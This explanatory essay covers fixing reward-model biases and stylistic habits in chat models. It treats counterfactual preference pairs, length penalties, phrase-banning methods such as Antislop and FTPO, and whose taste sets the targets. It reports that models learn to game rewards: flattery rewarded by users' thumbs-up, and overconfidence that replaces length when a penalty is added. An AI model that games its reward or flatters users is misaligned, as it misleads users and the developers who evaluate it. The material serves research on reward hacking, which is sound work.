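When annotators are following a bad rule, the most natural first step is to rewrite the guidelines, but there is little evidence of how well this works. Meta changed its guidelines and its data together, so the drop in emojis can't be attributed to either change alone.

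The effects of editing data are easier to measure. Meta's models overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each appearing in 3–4% of replies. Its team wrote a program that removed or thinned out repeated phrases in the SFT data and in the prompts for reinforcement learning. This reduced them by 60% in real conversations. Movva and colleagues edited labels instead. Arena's voters tended to prefer unsafe answers to refusals, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where this was clearest. A reward model trained on the edited data chose correctly on 46.2% of safety questions, up from 8.9% (random guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere.

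This worked because the researchers could identify the bad labels. Removing pairs to balance the data is less reliable, since Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model still gave longer replies higher scores after they had removed the advantage of longer replies from the data. A filter can also delete too much. Most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's training data were legitimate, so filtering out every creature word would also have removed useful answers about ponds.

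Developers can use counterfactual pairs to train a reward model on one feature directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither reply contained a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply. They then trained the reward models further on the original preferred replies paired with the rewritten rejected ones. The models' average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

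The average combines very different results for individual features. Disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured structure or flattery more often than people did, so the new pairs made them favour these features too little. The response with the feature is rejected in every added pair, so the pairs include no examples of when a list is better. A developer should therefore compare the reward model with people before correcting it, and add pairs only for features it favours more often than people do.

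Other researchers have redesigned the reward model itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, and reports less sensitivity to length and flattering openings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests two versions of its model on comparisons in which style deliberately conflicts with quality. It reports accuracies of 60.4% and 59.2%, modest gains of 2.7 and 2.0 points.

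### When another habit takes its place

Subtracting points for length is one of the simplest remedies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model by changing the reward to

> reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained the model four times at each of three λ values, 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer of TriviaQA's open questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

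An invented calculation illustrates how removing one reward can release another. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.3 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Long replies contain more hedges, so in the starting model's replies the two features have a correlation of −0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the formula for RLHF's optimum raises average confidence by

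> (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5) / β = 0.05 / β

standard deviations. The preference for length almost cancels the preference for confidence. If the developer removes the reward for length, the increase becomes 0.3 / β, six times as large, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

This fits the pattern in the experiment, but a simpler explanation is possible. A short reply has less room for hedges or for working out an answer, so the model might have become overconfident and less accurate even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. Either way, shortening the replies would have created a worse problem than it solved.

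Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. The trained model will write replies that aren't in the set, and the new habit may appear only in those. The researchers found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule this out, though the methods may still have worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues' figures, for example, describe reward models, and a chat model trained with the corrected scores could still develop a new habit.

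The researchers recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models. Developers can train each model on the corrected reward, or have it write many replies and keep the highest-scoring one. They should then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. In the earlier example, they would check whether "That sounds hard" had replaced "I hear you".

### Blocking phrases and giving instructions

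A developer can also intervene while the model writes, without changing the model itself. The crudest way is to ban the first token of an unwanted phrase, but this also bans every other word that starts with that token. If a program splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also bans "cat". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Antislop* on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Banning 8,000 patterns lowered the model's writing score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100 and made its text repetitive and incoherent.

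Their own method checks for banned phrases as the model writes. When a whole phrase has appeared, the method goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and has the model continue from there. They also developed FTPO, a training method that adjusts the model only at the points where a banned phrase would begin, and compared it with DPO on the same examples. The table gives the results for 8,000 patterns.

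| Method | Banned patterns removed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 |
| Going back and choosing again | 100% | Slightly higher |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 |

Going back slows the system. It cut the text produced per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000, though few products would need such long lists. FTPO avoids this slowdown but is less dependable on other models. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the team had to restrict the training to avoid damaging the model, and FTPO removed only 66% of the patterns. GPT-5 judged the writing, which was all fiction, and Paech and colleagues acknowledge that human raters still need to check the scores.

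A ban can also allow legitimate uses. Suppose a user asks for an essay on weaving and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "mural" next at 0.0005. A mild ban that divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100 leaves it about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the model still writes it. Where many other words would do, the same ban would usually remove it. At a suitable strength, the method blocked 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the user asked for them.

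The easiest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. Paech and colleagues say that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and can backfire, because the instruction mentions them. OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex also left the habit in GPT-5.5's parameters, and the company published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblins back. It gave no figures for how well the instruction worked. Such a prompt is useful while developers work on a better fix, but those who reuse the model's replies as training data should check how it writes without the prompt.

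### Whose taste should set the target

All of these methods need a target for how often a habit should appear, and the people who could set it disagree about what it should be. Paech and colleagues find overused phrases by comparing a model's stories with human writing, mostly from Reddit and old books. A word that is rare in those sources but common in Nigerian English could end up on the list. The researchers warn that their tools might suppress dialects and minority styles, and recommend that a person review any list before it is used.

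Meta found users' own reactions hard to interpret. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before reacting. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators and used users' reactions only to help select demonstrations.

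Annotators disagree too. Meta had three people judge each pair. Training a reward model on their choices barely improved its predictions of one randomly chosen annotator's preferences, but raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, though Meta treats it as noise.

In the dataset that Movva and colleagues used to study individual annotators, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference. A model trained to match the general preference would give that group the wrong format in most conversations. When the researchers adjusted this one preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the person's other choices slightly better.

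They left political and value-laden features out of this adjustment to avoid telling people only what they already believe. Agreement with the user needs the same caution. Giving people paragraphs because they like them is harmless, but agreeing with them for the same reason may mean giving them worse advice about their health or marriage. When a habit can make an answer wrong, developers should set the target for it by checking whether the answers are correct, even if users would prefer something else.
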